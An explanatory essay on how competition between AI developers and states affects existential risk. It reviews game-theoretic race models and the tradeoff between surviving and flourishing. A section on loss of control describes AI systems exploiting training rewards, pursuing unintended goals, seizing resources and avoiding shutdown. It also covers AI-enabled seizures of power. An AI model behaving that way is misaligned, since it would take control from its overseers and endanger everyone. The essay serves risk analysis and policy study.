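# Does competition between AI developers make catastrophe more likely, and what is a world that avoids it worth?

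## What does the question ask?

Companies and states compete to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals. Researchers disagree about how this competition affects the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Many think competition pushes each developer to take risks that it would refuse if it worked alone and that endanger everyone. Others think several rivals are safer than one, and point to the wealth and invention that uncoordinated competition has produced. Researchers also disagree about what would come after a catastrophe was avoided. Competition may continue to shape that world, and the value of avoiding the catastrophe depends on how good that world is.

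### Who competes, and for what

Four American companies lead the field: Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google, and SpaceXAI (the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX). Chinese developers such as Moonshot follow closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

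AI developers compete most immediately for revenue, and the lead can change within a year. OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025, nearly three times Anthropic's. For 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to be $53 billion, while OpenAI expects its own to be $35 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. The comparison favors Anthropic, which counts all its sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI excludes the partners' share. OpenAI has recently regained ground, partly by offering discounts to undercut Anthropic.

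Revenue attracts investment. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The companies need this money mostly for computing, on which Anthropic alone has committed to spend nearly $900 billion. Some of that spending goes to competitors. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google, another competitor, bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). So a developer can profit from the success of a rival it wants to beat. The companies also compete for staff. Former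 OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which lists the loss of key people among the risks to its business.

The governments of the United States and China stand to gain military and political power by winning an AI race. President Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite both as signs that Americans believe a race is under way. They doubt that China believes this, and see no clear public evidence that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than AGI) before Washington does. They also note that the United States has repeatedly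 loosened its own limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is a strange policy for a country in a race. They worry that talking about a race could lead the two countries to start one.

### Three things that people call competition

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Whether competition leads to racing depends largely on what a writer means by competition: the number of developers, how intensely they compete, or the absence of any authority that could bind them.

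The number of developers matters even if none is in a hurry. Suppose a new kind of system is dangerous, and each of five careful developers has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a single release is enough to cause disaster, the group is about four times as likely to cause one as any one member. This is the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides for everybody. Rendall and colleagues count it among the hazards of AI development and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. The effect is weaker if developers share the same methods and blind spots, because they would then tend to be wrong together, and five would be little more dangerous than one.

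The intensity of a contest is how much a little more effort changes a developer's chance of winning. If p(x, y) is that chance when the developer puts in effort x and its rival puts in y, intensity is the slope ∂p/∂x. The slope is nearly flat when the outcome is mostly luck or one side is years ahead, because extra work hardly changes the result. It is steep when the two are level and effort improves performance. The slope times the value of the prize is the reward for trying slightly harder. A contest between two developers can therefore be more intense than one among fifty. Gaps of a few months between developers suggest that the slope is steep at present, which is why Amodei could call a delay of only six weeks "substantial".

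The absence of a binding authority is also distinct from competition. Airlines compete hard for passengers, yet a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft whoever owns it. American law could in principle hold Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI to one standard. No court or agency has that kind of authority over both the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues observe that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom inside a state but is much harder to achieve outside one.

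An argument about one of these conditions need not hold for the others. A merger between two laboratories reduces the number of developers, but it could raise the intensity of competition if the merged company caught up with the leader. An enforceable treaty would supply an authority without changing the number of developers. Showing that closely matched rivals cut corners is not enough to make a case for monopoly, because a wide lead over many weak rivals would also reduce the intensity. Evidence about firms that compete under one legal system does not automatically apply to two states with no authority above them.

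### The catastrophes at issue

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race to superintelligence: a rival may overtake the country that started it, the race may lead to war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. The first danger mainly threatens the country that is overtaken. It becomes a catastrophe for everyone only if the winner gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or dictate to all rivals, and uses it terribly.

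War could come about in several ways. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a state that fears it is too slow may hand decisions about nuclear launch to machines; the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. AI capability is also harder to assess than a stock of planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A government might even start a preventive war, attacking before its rival's AI became overwhelming. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to picture one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over research that looks harmless. Preventive war is the most conditional part of their argument, because it seems to require leaders who both take superintelligence seriously and can see the other side getting close.

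The argument that humans could lose control of AI has more steps. Developers train AI systems by rewarding a proxy for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so that behaviour does not reveal which goal a system has. A system can pursue nearly any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal might take what humans need, even without malice. Rendall and colleagues hold that unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build than safe AGI, so a developer that neglects safety may build AGI first. Competition would also leave less time for safety research, draw money away from it and encourage secrecy. They argue that nobody can rule out loss of control, but do not claim that it is likely.

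Their paper mentions two more kinds of catastrophe only in passing. One is misuse, in which people use AI for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, stresses that whether this can happen depends on the safeguards each developer chooses and tests, so the number of developers matters. The other is seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI to rule everyone else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "destabilize the geopolitical order".

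Rivals might prevent a seizure of power, which complicates any simple case against competition. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to a healthy lead and then use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not strike first and Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. This last objection counts against one country racing to a monopoly, but also against monopolies reached in other ways, which is awkward for opponents of competition.

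Somebody could in principle have prevented a given misuse or accident by being more careful. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argues that other harms are structural. For example, the combustion engine led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and no one person could have averted them by acting better. If competition makes catastrophe more likely, it does so largely structurally, and replacing a reckless executive with a prudent one might change little.

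### Speed, safety and other people's risk

A courier firm, for example, may win customers by delivering faster than its competitors. Its drivers can save time by speeding, but they will crash more often. The firm therefore faces a safety-performance tradeoff, a choice between spending resources on getting ahead and on lowering the risk of disaster. To use invented numbers, speeding earns the firm an extra $20 a day, costs it an average of $5 a day in damaged vans and injured drivers, and costs pedestrians and other motorists $40. The firm gains $15 a day, but everyone together, including the firm, loses $25. The $40 is the safety externality, the part of the harm from risk-taking that falls on others.

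The tradeoff between safety and performance can exist without the externality. A driver alone on an empty road endangers nobody else but may still speed if the pay is good enough. The externality creates a gap between the risk that suits the driver and the risk that suits everybody. Some safety measures don't reduce performance. Customers avoid a courier who smashes their parcels, and they would avoid an AI system that deleted their files, so a competitive market rewards that kind of care. The tradeoff applies only to safety measures beyond those that also help a developer win.

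AI developers face the same choice at a larger scale. Dafoe argues that developers who believe they are in an intense winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to "cut corners". According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. With couriers, fines and liability insurance make the firm bear much of the $40, but that remedy may fail for AI. Nobody could sue after extinction, and Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

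Competitors suffer some of the external harm. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. So a developer has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful, but this doesn't give it a reason to slow down first.

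### Surviving and flourishing

Whether competition is good or bad on balance depends on more than the chance of disaster. The research group Forethought offers a way to combine the two halves of the question in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). Let extinction have a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of what one thinks could happen. The expected value of the future is then

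P(survival) × (expected value given survival) + P(no survival) × (expected value given no survival).

The second product is close to zero by definition, because "no survival" covers only events that lock in a future worth almost nothing. That leaves S × F, where Surviving (S) is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens this century, and Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future.

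Forethought counts a future as lost only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent dictatorship worth 5% of the best future would therefore count as survival and lower F, even though most of the possible value would be gone. A seizure of power can thus reduce either the chance of survival or F, depending on how bad the regime is. Forethought also assumes that nobody today can affect the odds of surviving later centuries, so it leaves those odds out of the comparison. Lasting competition might make that assumption false, because it could keep the world in danger long after 2100.

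Competition can change both S, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and F, the value of a world that avoids it. It may lower S by leading developers to cut corners, and lower F through what Dafoe calls value erosion, the loss of things people value because giving them up brings a competitive advantage. It may raise both if rivals keep one another from seizing power and the surviving world stays free and inventive. It may also move them in opposite directions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that competition lowers S from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises F from 0.4 to 0.5. The product of S and F rises from 0.36 to 0.40, so competition is worth the extra risk. If S fell to 0.7 instead, the product would be 0.35, and competition would not be worth the risk.

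The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on F. Raising S by one percentage point adds F/100 to the expected value, so safety work adds less value when F is low (and would do harm if F were negative, which Forethought assumes it is not). S and F are probably correlated as well. Forethought argues that a world which only just escapes catastrophe is likely to be badly run in other respects. Fierce competition could be one cause of this, in which case safety work would matter most for survival in the worlds where F is lowest.

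## Why would rivals take a risk that none of them wants?

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to explain why developers who want their rivals to be careful may still cut corners themselves. The models can show which features of a race would lead rational competitors to accept more danger, and how much each result depends on its assumptions. They cannot measure how likely a catastrophe is, because the researchers choose most of the numbers.

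### A race with one winner

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

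A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, the harm a team suffers if another wins. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford while staying ahead. If it chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way gives the runner-up about s − Δ, the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore overtakes if

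s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level that won't tempt the runner-up, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2, a fifth of the score it would give up for total safety, then at e = 0.5 it chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 0.6. At e = 1 it chooses 0.2, and the risk is 0.8. The leader would like to be safer, but then the runner-up would have a reason to overtake it. If the leader raised its safety from 0.4 to 0.5 at e = 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which it prefers to the 0.25 it would get by losing.

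Both teams are worse off for racing. With e = 0.5, the leader would get 1 and the runner-up 0.5 under total safety, but in the race they get 0.4 and 0.2. They stay there because neither gains by changing only its own choice, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium. To reach total safety, the runner-up would have to promise not to overtake a safer leader, and nothing in the model makes it keep such a promise.

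### More teams, more enmity, more information

To find the average risk before anyone knows who will lead, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), so each added team tends to shrink the lead that lets the winner take precautions.

The number of teams, n, affects how much safety each team chooses, even if no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the expected loss at s = μ/(en). With more teams, each wins less often, so its own carelessness is less likely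 to cause a disaster, and it chooses less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, in which teams know only their own capability or know everybody's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every capability | 42% | 67% |

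More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. Less enmity makes it safer. Halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%. Knowledge adds to the danger mainly because teams that learn they are close together cut safety to win.

More teams or more information can sometimes lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams but about 1.3% with five. When enmity and μ are both low, full information can be safer than knowing only one's own capability.

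The warning about information also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between two states in which luck also matters. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the better score wins. A state that is 0.2 ahead in score wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and almost always at m = 40. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races, the benefit of learning that a rival is far behind outweighs the harm of learning that it is close.

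Luck also softens the most extreme result in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is that if the top two teams are exactly level, Δ/e is zero and the winner takes no precautions, however mild the enmity. The payoffs in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model imply that two evenly matched states would choose a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. At e = 0.5, that is 0.8 when m = 5 and 0.1 when m = 40. Close rivals still cut corners, but they cut fewer when a small advantage is less certain to win.

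The Manhattan Project is a reason to doubt that rivals are safer when they know less about each other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that the United States did not know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, and that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Better information might have slowed that race. The results on enmity and the number of teams are more reliable than the advice to keep rivals uninformed.

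### Dividing money between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in doom.

Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. This is probably because a firm's safety spending makes its own AGI safer, which matters only if that firm wins. The same reasoning explains the n in Armstrong and colleagues' formula. Each firm wins half the time if there are two equal firms, and a tenth of the time if there are ten.

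As the number of firms grows, the danger can become so great that even the firm that builds AGI should expect to lose from it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size at which a firm's expected gain from achieving AGI becomes an expected loss, and firms still race when the market is larger than that.

It can be rational for a firm to take a risk it doesn't want if it believes a rival will take it anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −300 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. A firm would rather that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0. But if a rival builds it, the firm faces the same 30% chance of catastrophe with no prize, which is worth −90. So a firm that believes somebody will build AGI would rather win, because −20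 is better than −90.

Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. They think it may explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the technology, and why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The executives may have other reasons, such as believing that their own company is unusually careful or expecting regulation to burden smaller competitors more.

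Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical market size. Below that size, more resources can make AGI safer. Each firm expects to gain from AGI and wants to protect that gain, and Dziuda says that extra resources let it pursue safety and capability together. Above the critical size, more resources increase the risk. Firms expect to lose from AGI and race only because a rival's victory would be worse, so they would presumably use extra resources to try to win. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer but a concentrated one more dangerous.

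Given this result, Dziuda suggests that governments combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, though concentrating AI in a few hands may create other dangers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed helps in some environments, as do commitments by firms to go slower. If one firm can make such a promise convincingly, its competitors should slow down too.

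In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is less hopeful about promises by a single firm. He models a "takeoff" that starts with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A new laboratory brings its own computing power, whereas in the working paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it takes a share of a fixed total.

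Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard (roughly, the accumulated danger of catastrophe) before a laboratory will accept it. With N laboratories, the reduction must be at least

Nr + k(N − 1)v,

where r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, k is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and v is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In his main example, N = 3, r = 0.25%, k = 7.5% and v = 0.5, so the answer is about 8.3%. A rule that set one pace for all the laboratories would accept the month for a reduction of only 0.25%. It would count the danger to all of them, and it would have no reason to hurry for a prize that one of them will win anyway.

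In Gan's model, three racing laboratories finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan takes the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it is not evidence that the real danger is that high. The model is useful for showing what changes the figure. With two laboratories the chance of catastrophe is 53%, and with four it is 81%. If speed no longer helped to win the prize, the chance for three laboratories would fall to 12%. If each laboratory instead counted all the danger it created but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%. The laboratories race at full speed only when they both compete for the prize and ignore the danger they impose on others, because a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs a much smaller reward to speed up.

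In Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. Its rivals slow down in response only if the prize is large compared with what each surviving laboratory keeps anyway, and they speed up if the prize is small. In the main example, the prize is three times what each keeps, and a small slowdown by one laboratory leaves the others' pace unchanged. Whether a credible promise to slow down would slow competitors therefore depends on the size of the prize, which nobody knows.

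### A disaster that drops out of the decision

Many people expect that a race will stop once the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. He considers two players who could each deploy AGI now. Let V be the value of safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the cost of a disaster to each player, and q the chance that the AGI is safe. In a race where the winner takes everything, the player who deploys expects

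qV − (1 − q)D − I,

and the other player expects −(1 − q)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it disappears when a player compares them. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever qV is greater than I, or V > I/q, whether the disaster would cost a billion dollars or end humanity.

Suppose I = 10, D = 200 and q = 0.8, in invented units. A player prefers to go first if AGI is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than (10 + 0.2 × 200)/0.8 = 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If D rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 262.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without making anyone wait.

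Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the consequences of a failed strike are a reason not to attack. In his model, a player that refrains from deploying AGI cannot expect the same, because its rival deploys instead.

The incentive to deploy is stronger if each player thinks itself more careful than the other. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.78. It then thinks that going first reduces the risk for everybody, and the value AGI must have for it to deploy falls from 12.5 to 7.5. If D is 1,000, the player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, so the players most afraid of disaster then have the strongest reason to hurry.

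Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that humanity survives, would not slow the race by itself. It might convince everyone that D, the damage from a catastrophe, is larger, but D does not affect the decision. He makes an exception for an accident that leads governments to change the payoffs. In the example, a penalty of 2D = 400 for deploying an unsafe AGI, or a guarantee that the loser gets about 44% of the prize, would raise the lower limit to 112.5, the point at which AGI becomes worthwhile for the two players together. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the damage of a global catastrophe, though smaller penalties would still help.

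Tan's argument about warning shots covers only one lesson people might draw from an accident. They might also learn that AI is harder to control than they thought, which lowers q. In his formula, a fall in q from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the value at which players deploy, from 12.5 to 25, because a winner is less likely to enjoy the prize. The race would remain dangerous, since 25 is still far below the value at which deployment would make sense for either player, but the formula does not support the claim that accidents have no effect.

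Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, come close to the opposite conclusion about how the size of the disaster affects the race. In their model, two states each choose to race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause for safety. The harm from losing control is measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, and can exceed it. If the harm is large enough, each state is better off pausing whatever the other does. If it is small and the states are nearly level, both race. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

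The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens if a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys at once, so the player gives up the prize without reducing the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that pauses may still win, and then its caution has removed some of the danger. Tan says that models in which a terrible disaster leads to cooperation describe the time before a race, while his describes a race already under way. He also accepts that a leader could ignore the pressure if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far behind, although the rival might launch an unsafe system in desperation as the leader neared the finish.

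Tan's assumption is therefore plausible for American companies that are a few months apart, but less plausible for a country that leads by up to a year. In both cases, it matters whether the danger is the same no matter who deploys the AI.

### Changing the assumptions

A race with a single prize produces the worst results in these models, and sharing the prize can prevent them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model in *Racing to the Precipice* by having teams pledge to give a fixed share of their enormous profits to good causes if they win. The pledge narrows the difference between winning and losing, which has the same effect as reducing enmity. In the earlier example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.5 had a safety level of 0.4. If the teams value donated profits at three-quarters of profits they keep, a pledge of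 two-thirds lowers effective enmity to 0.2, and the leader can choose total safety. This requires every competitor to sign and to trust the winner to pay, even though the winner may be powerful enough to defy the courts.

Developers would still take too much risk if they shared the prize, because each bears only part of the harm its risk-taking could cause. When speed doesn't help anyone win in Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 12%, twice what it is under a common rule. The most reckless racing occurs only when the prize is concentrated. A single prize describes the current market poorly, because several AI companies earn billions at once and the lead changes hands. It would fit better if AGI gave its first owner a decisive advantage.

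Rewards earned during the race matter too. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which developers copy whichever strategy has earned the most. Unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. When the race is short, the prize is huge and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, safe behavior spreads without regulation if the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behavior spreads even though the developers would do better if all were safe. Below 33%, they do better as a group by taking the risk, and regulation would make them poorer.

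In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and safe developers usually do well. Regulation may then suppress risks worth taking. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find less unsafe behavior and less need for regulation when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. Both models count only the developers' own gains and losses as social welfare, but a risk of 30% might suit the developers and be intolerable to everyone else.

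The fixed tradeoff between speed and safety is also doubtful. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by the same amount, although some precautions help a developer win customers. Better safety research also reduces risk less than one might expect, because laboratories respond by going faster. In Gan's model, making this research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, the chance falls only to 66%.

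Racing may also make safety research less productive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much of this research aims to measure how dangerous a system is. Such measurements are much less useful if competition prevents a developer from holding back when the results are bad. The developer would then have made less progress on safety by the time it reached any given level of capability. A model that assumes a fixed tradeoff would therefore understate the harm of racing.

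A larger lead can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and co-authors in which a wide gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A laggard that cannot bear to lose may gamble on a technology it has not learned to control. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to reduce its risks. It finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is weak.

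Most of these models also have players choose only once, whereas real developers can see what their rivals do and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that firms that choose their speed repeatedly can sometimes hold each other to a pause, which undermines the claim that racing is the only rational choice. Repeated choice also gives information about rivals a benefit that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out, because a developer can hardly reward a rival's restraint without seeing it.

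Tan's result depends on a disaster harming both players equally. If the player who deploys would lose 200 and the other 150, the two losses no longer cancel out, and the value at which players deploy doubles from 12.5 to 25. If the other player would lose 250, that value falls to zero. A company therefore has more reason to wait if its mistakes would mostly harm its own country than if they would mostly harm others. Equal harm is a fair assumption for human extinction but a poor one for a cyberattack or a failed power grid.

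Like Tan, Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the loser's AI can cause one too, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows. A state then gets less protection from its own precautions, because its rival's carelessness can still harm it. Several companies already sell powerful AI at the same time, so their model is closer to present conditions.

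Finally, the harm in these models falls on the competitors, while in reality most of it would fall on people outside the race. Gan's common rule maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves out losses to anyone else. Even developers who coordinated perfectly could therefore go faster than the public would want.

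## Can rivals restrain one another?

A developer that can see and respond to its rival's moves has a reason to slow down that it wouldn't have in a one-off choice, because the rival may slow down in response. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Governments would have much less to enforce if companies paced themselves out of self-interest.

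### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when rivals would restrain one another. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, a yearly rate of disaster that may grow as capability rises further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause while above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up with the systems they have already built.

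If a firm has capability A and its rival has B, the firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, two equally capable firms that race at full speed both increase their profits at rate α − β. If they pace, moving together along the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no hazard.

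Let r be the rate at which the firms discount future profits, and let λ be the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would cost a racing firm as much as the actual, changing one. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) and racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. Suppose g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1. Profits then grow by about 10% a year in a race and 5% under pacing, and the condition is λ ≥ 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year. The firms do better by pacing if racing carries at least a one-in-twenty chance of disaster each year. Firms that also cared about the public's losses would pace at a lower hazard.

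A firm whose rival will race whatever happens has a harder choice. If it leads and slows to the threshold, it gives up growth at rate α rather than α − β, because the rival's progress eats into its profits either way. Racing therefore remains a sensible reply to racing until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, that limit is 0.15, and the model has three regions:

| Effective hazard per year | What self-interested firms can sustain |
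|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

Between the two limits, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the rival never slows down, a leader that does earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while one that races at once earns 0.3448. The difference is only 1.5%, but it makes racing the better reply.

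Under the pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader eventually slows or pauses to let it. Both firms then keep level with the threshold. The strategy fails if safety is too far behind capability, because waiting would give up too much growth and leave the firms exposed to disaster for most of the wait, so the leader keeps racing. Restraint is therefore easier to start before capability gets far ahead of safety.

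Faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier to sustain, because pacing then gives up less growth. At g = 0.9, the lower limit falls from 0.05 to 0.01. It can also help if each firm threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. But no threat makes permanent pacing worthwhile below the lower limit, where each firm would do better in a race. For some values, the firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, so the restraint that suits them is not always safe.

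The 5% figure comes from invented inputs, so it is not an estimate. In the model, both firms also know where the safety threshold lies and how dangerous it is to cross. Real developers disagree about both, and a firm that puts the hazard at 0.02 has no selfish reason to pace, no matter how worried its rival is.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race for the whole lag before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps. With g = 0.5 and a lag of one year, the lead equals half a year of development at full speed.

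With the earlier values, a 20% annual discount rate on profits, and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, their formula implies that a hazard of 0.08 makes cheating worthwhile only if the lag exceeds about 2.2 years. At a hazard of 0.06, that limit falls to about eight months. Above 0.15, no lag makes cheating worthwhile, because the danger alone is reason enough to pace.

A firm can therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. This would shorten the lag only if the evaluator could tell competitors or the public what it found. An evaluator bound to secrecy might still make the firm safer, but it would not reassure a rival.

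### Leaders, laggards and rival states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But states care about more than profit, and some would take a large risk to keep an enemy from winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that choose both when to deploy a risky technology and which version to deploy. The most capable version they know how to build is more likely to win, and more likely to cause a disaster, than a weaker version they understand well. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so a state that is behind may catch up.

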